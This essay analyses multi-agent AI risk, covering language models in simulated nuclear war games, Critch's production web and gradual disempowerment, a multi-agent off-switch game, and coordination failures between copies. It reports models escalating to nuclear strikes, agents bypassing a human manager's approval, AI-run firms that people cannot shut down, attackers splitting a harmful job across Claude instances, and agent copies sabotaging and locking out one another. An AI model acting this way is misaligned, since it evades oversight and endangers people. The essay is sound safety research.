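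Hubinger replied that humans with AI assistants would bargain much more safely than a misaligned AI. He may be right, but Fearon designed his model to explain wars between rational human leaders. AI assistants loyal to such leaders would have the same secrets to keep and the same reasons to distrust a rival's promises.

Clifton used surrogate goals as an example of a safeguard that every bargainer may need to adopt. If both governments start with the same model and its developer has already built in the technique, both will have it. If the technique becomes available after they have modified their copies, they will have to negotiate over adopting it.

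The last channel is that similar systems tend to succeed or fail together. Clifton's example was a design that tends to produce mesa-optimizers, whose goals might differ because different principals had tuned them. Such a shared flaw can make war more or less likely, depending on whether one flawed system is enough to start it. Suppose that 10% of systems commit themselves recklessly. If war breaks out only when both sides do so, unrelated systems will fight in 1% of pairings and identical ones in 10%. If one reckless system is enough, for example because it strikes first, unrelated systems will fight in 19% of pairings and identical ones still in 10%.

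### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with language models provide some evidence about how AI systems behave in a crisis. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a war game, with a single model controlling every nation in each simulation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that most models escalated, and that some fell into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear strikes. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Sharing a model didn't guarantee peace, but the study didn't compare copies with mixed groups, so it can't show whether sharing a model made peace more likely.

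In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises between two nuclear-armed states, using 21 games played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action at the same time. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and didn't have to match the announcement. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear move more severe than its player had chosen. Only that player knew it was an accident, which is the kind of private information that Fearon describes.

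At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed off after a nuclear move only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but each side's gain in territory was the other's loss. The games are therefore better evidence about how models pursue victory than about whether they would accept a good settlement.

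Each model also played one game against a copy of itself. GPT-5.2's copies played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, although one side slowly lost ground. Gemini's copies took their first nuclear step on turn 1. Claude's copies took theirs on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. On turn 5, one Claude copy described the crisis as an extremely dangerous spiral but chose an expanded nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked. Fearon describes the same motive in states that fight to discourage future challengers.

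Payne suggests that copies of Claude escalated so fast because each believed the other's threats. Three games, each from a different scenario, are too few to establish that. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that each model faced an opponent as restrained or as aggressive as itself. In one scenario, copies of GPT-5.2 used no nuclear weapons against each other, but the same scenario led to tactical nuclear strikes when GPT-5.2 played Claude.

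But GPT-5.2's restraint depended on whether it faced a deadline. Against the other models, it won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, because it escalated sharply as time ran out. Two copies could therefore behave very differently if only one was short of time.

Copies of a model may give different advice in the same situation. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend actions in 76 kinds of nuclear crisis, putting each prompt to each model five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or strikes most often when they were advising North Korea. These were single recommendations rather than games, but they suggest that an agent can't reliably predict what its copy will do by asking what it would do itself, especially if the copy serves another state.

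The models also differed from one another. Baidu's ERNIE chose nuclear threats or strikes 8% of the time, and GLM, another Chinese model, 23%. On escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, but that part of the study had a third as many scenarios, so it was less likely to detect a difference.

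In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such systems already advise human strategists. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their leaders could still rely on an AI system to estimate a rival's strength and resolve, and in Fearon's model a wrong estimate can be enough to start a war.

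## Competitive processes that no single AI system controls

An existential catastrophe could also happen without any AI system attacking anyone. Companies that compete by handing work to AI may each have good reasons for every step, yet together they could remove people from decisions that human survival depends on. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), using a main example he called the production web.

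### The production web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with an understanding of language. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants, which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software direct their staff, and some companies even automate the chief executive's job.

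Companies that keep people in charge fall behind because automated rivals respond faster, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively. If a steelmaker's board takes a week to approve a contract that a rival's software signs in a minute, a builder in a hurry will buy from the rival.

The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities then trade more and more with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a network that no longer needs anything from outside companies. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

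At this stage goods are plentiful and very cheap, so people have little to complain about. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail that ordinary payments leave. Antitrust law doesn't help because its test is whether consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Each company is roughly maximising production in its industry, but its software's real objectives are whatever it learned in training during the early boom.

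People eventually agree that these objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then they can't shut the companies down, because the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone and gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

### Why replacing one agent changes nothing

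Critch retold the story with different details, but humanity dies out in every version. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence.

Critch calls this kind of competition a robust agent-agnostic process. "Agent-agnostic" means the outcome hardly depends on which agents carry out which steps, and "robust" means the process tends to recover when disturbed. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

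Competition recovers from disturbances because it rewards whoever produces more quickly and cheaply. Suppose one board in the production web dismisses its AI manager and rehires people. Its prices rise, and its customers move to rivals, which expand to serve them. The same would happen if the board chose a more cautious AI system that worked more slowly. In either case, the economy would keep moving towards full automation.

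Mutual deterrence can work the same way. Critch imagines two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if its own detection system reports an attack. A false alarm then kills everyone, whether a machine launches the weapons or a human officer follows standing orders.

Critch doesn't treat these processes as agents with aims of their own. If one of them destroyed humanity, he thinks it would be equally true to say that many agents did it together and that competitive pressure did it. The first description suggests giving every agent a strong preference for human survival, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

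The story expands on a danger discussed in an earlier research agenda by Critch and David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which considers unemployment from automation as a slippery slope towards extinction from automation. In Critch's terms, the production web is a problem of multi/multi delegation, where many people or organisations hand decisions to many AI systems. He thought that technical researchers worried about extinction had neglected such problems and focused instead on making one system do what one user wants.

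### Would aligned companies let their owners die?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that competition alone doesn't explain the ending. A company run by aligned AI would also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. But it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want to survive. If oxygen were running out, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as other companies' AI worked to secure electricity, and would explain the problem to the board before it was too late. If the companies do none of this, Christiano argued, their AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense.

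Critch replied with an account of how a board could lose control of an AI that follows its instructions. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the members' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal, which antitrust law makes harder.

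Critch also thought it dangerous to treat alignment as all or nothing, because tiny imperfections can add up. If each decision preserved 99.99% of a company's alignment with its owners, about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically none after a million. This arithmetic assumes that the errors compound and that nobody corrects them, which seems unlikely if the AI understands what its owners want.

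Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when an AI pleases its board with each decision but drifts away from what the board really wants. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "misalignment" means. The more important disagreement is about how much a company loses by continuing to serve people.

Christiano thought the loss would be tiny. Imagine investors who differ only in how much of their income they reinvest, and suppose wealth grows in proportion to that fraction. If one investor reinvests a fraction *s*, the average is *S*, and the economy grows to *G* times its original size, then:

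investor's new share of the economy = old share × *G*<sup>(*s*/*S*) − 1</sup>

In Christiano's example, the average investor reinvests 99% of their income, one investor reinvests 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He estimated that this investor's share would fall by about half, but the formula gives a drop of about 31%. Either way, the investor can spend 5% of an enormous income on human purposes and remain important. Someone who reinvested only 50% would keep about 1% of their original share, although their wealth would still grow about a hundredfold.

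Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but expected companies that ignored human values to gain an important early advantage. He imagined a subculture in one country that puts production first. It makes the country more productive than its rival, and the rival then allows a similar subculture to grow so that it can keep up. Each step is too small to prompt the two countries' leaders to negotiate. Christiano asked why this subculture would get ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future.

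Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would stand by. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had well over a third of the world economy. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if honest AI advisers warned their leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die. Shulman accepted that this might fail if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers. Critch put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover of the world by a single power.

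Christiano also wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he considered similar to Critch's story in many ways. Assessing both, Rohin Shah thought that failures of alignment and failures of coordination each made such stories much more plausible, and that eliminating either one would make them implausible. Critch agreed, but the three differed over where an extra researcher would do the most good. Critch favoured work on bargaining and cooperation, because technology companies already had strong incentives to make their systems do what the companies want. Shah and Christiano favoured alignment, though Shah thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than this choice.

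Shah's assessment seems right for the production web. Well-aligned AI would warn shareholders and give them a way to use their wealth to survive, which makes Critch's ending much less likely. But this would help only if shareholders acted on the warning, and a board that fears its rivals may knowingly choose speed over control. Christiano's argument also covers only people whom some AI system serves, and a company's AI can serve shareholders perfectly while doing nothing for people who own no shares.

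### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) makes a wider argument about the economy, culture and the state, and people without shares are central to it. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but more importantly because the systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, people lose influence even if no single AI system has become more dangerous.

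People influence what companies produce by spending the money they earn from work. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, wages no longer give people this influence. Competition pushes companies to automate, and people have less reason to learn skills that a machine will soon have, which makes the next round of automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which AI eventually takes over every task. In the model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would be little reassurance that wages won't collapse later.

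Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that destroyed every community that held it would eventually disappear. AI systems could keep such a belief alive by passing it to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. A few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model.

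Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve as soldiers. This has given even autocrats a reason to educate people and keep some of their support. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines for its administration and defence would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so each loss of human influence could make the others harder to reverse.

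Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through investments or government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment through goods whose supply doesn't grow, such as land. If an investor's wealth grows a hundredfold while the economy and land prices grow 10,000-fold, the investor can afford only about 1% as much land as before. Cheap entertainment and medicine would not make up for that if the investor could no longer afford somewhere to grow food.

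One objection is that people would notice and prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the institutions people would use to resist, such as the state, would be under the same pressures. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Citizens who can still vote could tax AI profits and distribute shares in AI companies well before their labour loses its value. One reader of Critch's post also argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may reject automation. Either would give people more time to act.

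*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual loss of human influence for all assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption during the decline. The assumption matters because a long interruption could leave people with enough economic and political power to change the rules. But an interruption wouldn't help much if the same companies then resumed racing under the same incentives.

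Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Christiano's objection still applies to people with substantial wealth and loyal AI advisers. It is weaker for everyone else, since a government whose AI is fully aligned with it may no longer need its citizens.

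### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

People could reverse a harmful trend more easily if AI systems always let people correct them or shut them down, a property called corrigibility. ARCHES includes corrigibility among its research directions but warns against assuming, without enough testing, that a solution will carry over to a high-stakes setting. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible can fail to be corrigible as a group, even when they all serve the same person.

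They started from an existing model of a single agent, which can act immediately, ask a human for permission or switch itself off. The human knows what the action is worth but sometimes makes mistakes. For example, the human might approve an action worth 1 only 73% of the time, and one worth −1 as often as 27% of the time. Asking lets the human stop a harmful action but risks losing a useful one. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it prefers to ask, or is indifferent, when

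|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

where *β* measures how error-prone the human is. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the agent asks as long as it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to one marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, so either would ask permission if it were alone. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. These are the values each agent expects, with the first agent's listed first:

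| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The table leaves out the option of scrapping a campaign, which is always worse for an agent than asking. Agent 1 does better by launching whether agent 2 launches or asks, because asking might lead the manager to run only agent 2's campaign. Agent 2 would ask if agent 1 did, but since agent 1 will launch, agent 2 launches too. Both agents bypass the manager, although each would expect a better result if both asked.

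The group stays corrigible when the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues found that even small departures from this condition can break the result. This can happen even when the agents have identical beliefs. Suppose two agents both expect each campaign to be worth 0.4 alone, but running both adds an extra 0.15. If one agent launches, the other's campaign adds an expected 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so the other launches without asking. The same reasoning applies to the first agent, so both launching is an equilibrium even for two perfect copies that serve the same manager.

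An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the problem with an example about rival governments. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to the undersea cables that carry internet traffic, and each can either act at once or wait for its own government. If both wait, diplomacy gives each a payoff of 6. If both act, they interfere with each other and each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

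Similarity could help here much more easily than in a prisoner's dilemma. Each system should wait if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of waiting. Two copies in the same position could therefore both wait if each predicts the other from its own reasoning, and this doesn't require evidential decision theory. They could also both act if their training had taught them to expect the worst of rivals.

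In these small models, the agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Communication might let them agree to wait, although they might also lie. The basic finding matters beyond the models because safety tests often examine one system at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real group that was more dangerous than its members appeared. Attackers known as GTG-1002 used Claude to split a harmful job into tasks that nobody could have recognised as dangerous individually, then gave the tasks to other instances of Claude.

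### What similarity does to the race

In the first version of the production web, companies across nearly every industry use variants of one published algorithm. This is close to the homogeneous takeoff that Hubinger predicted, but the similarity between the systems doesn't prevent the disaster, because each copy follows its own company's instructions and competes with that company's rivals.

The AI systems in the story also coordinate quite well. They trade smoothly, and in a faster version, three networks of self-replicating factories avoid conflict by dividing the Earth between them. The human boards and governments fail to agree on restraint. The production web could therefore happen even if Hubinger is right that similar AI systems coordinate easily.

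Critch suspected that similarity might even speed up this competitive process. Wei Dai had suggested that groups with unified values outcompete groups with mixed ones because they coordinate better. Critch thought that the production-minded parts of rival cultures might cooperate on the basis of their shared values and overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano asked for an example and objected that, although American and Chinese widget makers would produce more widgets if they shared their methods, an American company that gave its methods away would lose out to one that sold them. This objection is convincing as long as each company seeks its own growth, because that goal is indexical, so two companies that both have it want different things.

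Systems that really shared a goal could do better. If the AI at every company wanted humanity to survive, the systems could agree to keep human oversight and leave enough farmland for people, provided they all did so. If they could inspect one another or merge, they might also be able to make the agreement binding.

However, a board that was losing business could replace its restrained AI with a more aggressive one. Competition would favour that board for the same reason it favoured companies that replaced their human managers. A few outsiders could also undo the agreement. If 99 equally large companies double in size every two years and one outsider that starts at the same size doubles every year, the outsider will be as large as all the others combined after about 13 years.

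So an agreement between similar systems would need rules that also bind their owners and outsiders. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring groups of AI agents as they operate and using rewards and penalties to make compliance the most profitable choice. Governments could apply such rules to every company, whatever model it used. They would also have to decide which agreements to permit, since a promise between competitors to slow down for safety can closely resemble a cartel's promise to produce less.

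## Failures that similarity causes

Some failures happen because AI systems are alike, or become much worse when they are. Competition, by contrast, can push people out of important decisions whether or not the competing systems are alike.

### When identical agents have to differ

Agents that reason identically succeed automatically in the driving game, where they need to match, but fail automatically when they need to differ. For example, suppose two delivery robots need to recharge and there are two charging points. The robots run the same program on the same information, and the program always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. If it picks the left-hand point, both robots go there and collide. If it then tries the other point, both go right and collide again. This can repeat forever, and a cleverer program won't help if both robots still reason identically.

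If each robot tosses its own coin, they collide half the time on the first attempt, but the chance that they collide ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. The tosses have to be independent, and two copies that start their random number generators from the same seed will get the same tosses. The surest solution, as with Hofstadter's telegrams, is to assign roles. If robot 1 always uses the left-hand point and robot 2 the right-hand one, they never collide.

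Language models have this problem too. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested them on a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat and everyone waits for a neighbour to let go, which engineers call a deadlock.

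In each game, one model played all five philosophers, who acted simultaneously and couldn't talk. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of its games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Computer scientists solved this problem decades ago, but no model did better than agents that moved at random, which deadlocked in 13% of games. With 20 to 30 games per model, GPT-5.2's result is statistically indistinguishable from random play.

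Gemini stopped deadlocking when Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left first. Telling the philosophers to wait a turn or two at random and giving them three rounds of discussion before each move also worked. A single round barely helped, probably because all the agents announced their plans at once and couldn't adjust to one another. The study varied the rules but not the mix of models, so a table of different models might deadlock just as often. But it is good evidence that copies need some difference in role or timing, and that they don't reliably create one themselves.

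In larger groups, the same problem appears as congestion. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and a trip takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on the road. If all the drivers use copies of a navigation program that picks whichever road was emptier yesterday, they will all take the same road and spend 30 minutes on it. The next day they will all take the other one. If they split evenly, each trip would take 20 minutes. Coin tosses work almost perfectly here, because 1,000 tosses will divide nearly evenly between the two roads.

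*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists herding by trading agents, which makes prices volatile, among the dangers in an AI-run electricity grid. It also lists chaotic markets caused by dissimilar agents, so replacing copies with a variety of systems wouldn't necessarily stabilize the market.

In the game of chicken, two copies that always make the same choice either both swerve or both go straight, so one can never give way to the other. Copies that reason causally are in more danger than copies that reason evidentially, because if each expects the other to swerve, both go straight and crash. If the drivers randomise independently, each gets an average payoff of only 5/3. A traffic light that chose one driver at random to go would raise that average to 3 and prevent crashes, and neither driver would gain by disobeying it alone. Rival states would need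 a light that they both trusted, and each would be tempted to announce in advance that it would ignore a red light.

### Habits that fail with strangers

Agents trained with copies of themselves can also fail when paired with anyone else. Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which a program improves by playing with or against copies of itself. This has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Hammond and colleagues explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because they often have many incompatible solutions.

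*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid each other. They learn through self-play to swerve to one side, but chance determines which side during training, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tests coordination with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In its simplest game, two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their training partner. But an agent from another run has probably settled on a different lever, so the expected score in cross-play is only 1/9, or about 0.11. Both players would do better to choose the 0.9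 lever, because it is the only one with a different score from the rest.

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method, other-play, that finds such solutions. The two methods maximise different things:

self-play: *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>)

other-play: the average of *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *φ*(*π*<sub>2</sub>)) over all *φ*

Here *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub> are the players' strategies, *J* is their expected score, and *φ* is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. A strategy that depends on arbitrary labels scores badly after shuffling, so training discourages it.

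Hu and colleagues also tested the methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. For example, one agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard the first card", and its new partner took this to mean "play the second card".

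These agents had the same goal and learning method, and differed only in network layout, the random numbers used in training, or both. This is strong evidence against assuming that similarly built systems will coordinate easily, unless they are exact copies.

Other-play, which shuffled the colours of the cards, raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random numbers, so its score with near-copies was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

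Later research hasn't solved the problem. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes agents trained by self-play in a cooking game, who learned to communicate by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Other-play helped in most kitchens, but scores with unfamiliar partners remained far below those with familiar ones.

All these agents learned their games from scratch and had no human language. Language models have learned many human conventions, which is why so many of them name oak when asked for a tree, and they can usually talk to each other. But fine-tuning can give them incompatible habits. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. The fine-tuned models failed to clear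 a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models.

The researchers deliberately chose opposite rules, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such clashes will happen. It does suggest that a common origin does little to prevent clashes between models that have been trained into different habits. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to prevent many failures of this kind, except when agents must act in a split second or communicating would take too many resources.

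### A few uniform groups

Traffic made up of a few large groups of cars, each group running its own program, could be more dangerous than traffic where every car runs the same program or every car runs a different one. Cars running the same program would swerve in compatible directions. If every car ran a different program, each would constantly meet unfamiliar ones, and its developer would have to make it slow down and check. With a few large groups, cars would meet unfamiliar programs too rarely to make that caution worthwhile, but often enough to crash.

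For example, a car might earn 1 point when it passes another smoothly and 0 when they crash. It can rely on its habit, which works only within its own group, or slow down and check, which always works but earns 0.9. If 95% of its meetings are with cars from its group, the habit earns 0.95 on average, so a developer who looks only at this score will choose the habit. One meeting in twenty will then end in a crash. If every crash also does 2 points of harm to bystanders for each car involved, the average result is 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, which is lower than the result under either full uniformity (1) or full diversity (0.9).

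This result depends on developers ignoring the harm to bystanders and on strangers being rare. Both conditions could hold for military AI. Each country's systems would mostly deal with one another and might meet a rival's systems only in a crisis. For example, one country's systems might have learned among themselves that switching off a radar is a calming signal, while its rival's systems treat it as preparation for an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that military rivals can mistake errors for deliberate actions, and that automation may leave people less time to check.

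### Mistakes that every copy makes

Organisations often guard against mistakes by having several systems check the same thing. Suppose ten AI systems each review a dangerous order, any one of them can block it, and each wrongly approves it 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all ten approve the order is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>, which is practically zero.

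Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all ten, such as a flaw in their base model. All ten then fail together with probability of about 0.1 × 0.01, or 10<sup>−3</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−2</sup> for a single checker. The nine extra checkers make the order only ten times less likely to get through, and adding a thousand more would make almost no difference. The share of failures with a common cause may be higher than a tenth, since rival companies' models often make the same mistakes on exams.

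As with reckless commitments, copies are safer than independent systems when a single failure is enough to do the damage. If each of ten systems has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% when they fail independently and 1% when they always fail together.

*Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, explains why people may not notice a shared mistake. If copies of one model check each other's work and all make the same error, their supervisors see agreement and take it as confirmation. The institute recommends adding human reviewers and rule-based checks, and treating unanimity in an ambiguous or unfamiliar case as a possible warning sign. In mid-2025, it considered this danger largely theoretical. The newer evidence it cites comes from models' answers to test questions, which is weaker than evidence of deployed systems failing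 together.

### Why everyone may choose the same system

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that competitors can each have good reason to adopt the same algorithm and all end up worse off, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces and nothing unusual goes wrong.

In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, then hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

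The proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the applicant ranked first on either list must still be better on average than the one ranked second on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate.

A small example shows how the loss arises. There are three applicants, two good and one bad. A human evaluator ranks the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. For the algorithm, the figures are 10%, 40% and 50%. If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire makes a bad choice 10% of the time. The other firm often has to take the second name on the same list, and it makes a bad choice 40% of the time. With separate human evaluators, those figures are 20% and 28%, because the second firm has its own ranking. Averaged over the order of hiring, the firms' chances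 of a good hire are:

| | B uses its own evaluator | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own evaluator | 76%, 76% | 74%, 83% |
| A uses the algorithm | 83%, 74% | 75%, 75% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms adopt the algorithm and end up with 75% instead of 76%.

The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that such losses may be small more generally. It derives a limit on the total loss in a model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Individual applicants could still suffer badly if every employer relied on the same algorithm and it misjudged them.

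The same incentive could do more harm when companies choose safeguards. It is sensible for a company to buy the most accurate AI checker available, but if all its competitors buy the same one, society loses the protection of having checkers with different blind spots. No single company bears all the harm from that loss.

### What would make a shared failure permanent

Most shared failures end when somebody fixes them. Sienicki and Sienicki examine what else would have to go wrong for an AI failure to become existential. They distinguish common-mode failures, in which several services fail under the same conditions, from cascades, in which one service's failure brings down another.

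The two can occur together. For example, power companies in many countries might use copies of a system that makes the same mistake during an unusual heatwave. The blackouts would cut off communications, which would slow the crews restoring power. Governments might still have engineers and fuel but no way to direct them where they are needed.

Even a disaster on that scale would be existential only if people could never recover from it. For outcomes that involve such a catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki write:

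P(catastrophe and existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*)

Here *Q* is the chance that, after the catastrophe begins, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of influence over its future. They don't estimate *Q* or the chance of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were 10<sup>−3</sup>, as with the ten checkers, and *Q* were 99%, the existential risk would be 10<sup>−5</sup>. Raising *Q* to 99.9% would then reduce that risk as much as making the catastrophe ten times less likely.

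Several things keep *Q* high. People live all over the world, and some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others, so a failure that destroyed global institutions would not cause extinction unless something further killed every survivor. Alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can also stop a failure from spreading, if they still work in the conditions that caused it. A backup control room that runs the same model would probably make the same mistake in the same heatwave. Manual controls, food stocks and a separately built communications network would protect people much better.

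Collisions and deadlocks are usually easy to notice, and a rule about who goes first can prevent them from happening again. They are most dangerous when the first one can't be undone, as in a nuclear war.

A shared flaw in alignment could be much harder to correct. If the AI systems that people use to find mistakes have the same flaw as the systems they check, people may not get the warning that a blackout or other obvious failure would give. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend protections against this kind of gradual disempowerment, including human expertise, infrastructure that doesn't depend on the same systems, and institutions that can take decisions back. People would have to maintain these protections before they knew they needed them, while competition gave companies a reason to cut them as an unnecessary expense.

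## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

If similar AI systems coordinate easily, copies of one model should coordinate most easily. Many experiments use groups of copies because they are the simplest to set up. Some of these groups fail to coordinate, which shows that identical weights aren't enough. Similarity may explain why others succeed, but testing this requires a comparison with a mixed group, which few studies include.

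### Three copies with incompatible orders

In the house sale, two copies of one model serve clients who want different things. The closest experiment is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models and used only those in the study. In each episode, three instances of the same model had four hours to rewrite one piece of server software, but each had orders to use a different programming language. Each instance worked from its own computer, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model.

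With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. The researchers sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one refused to continue. Others ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, and some were never resolved.

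Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the study, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In every episode, the agents had identical weights, so identical weights are compatible with outcomes ranging from lasting sabotage to near-universal peace.

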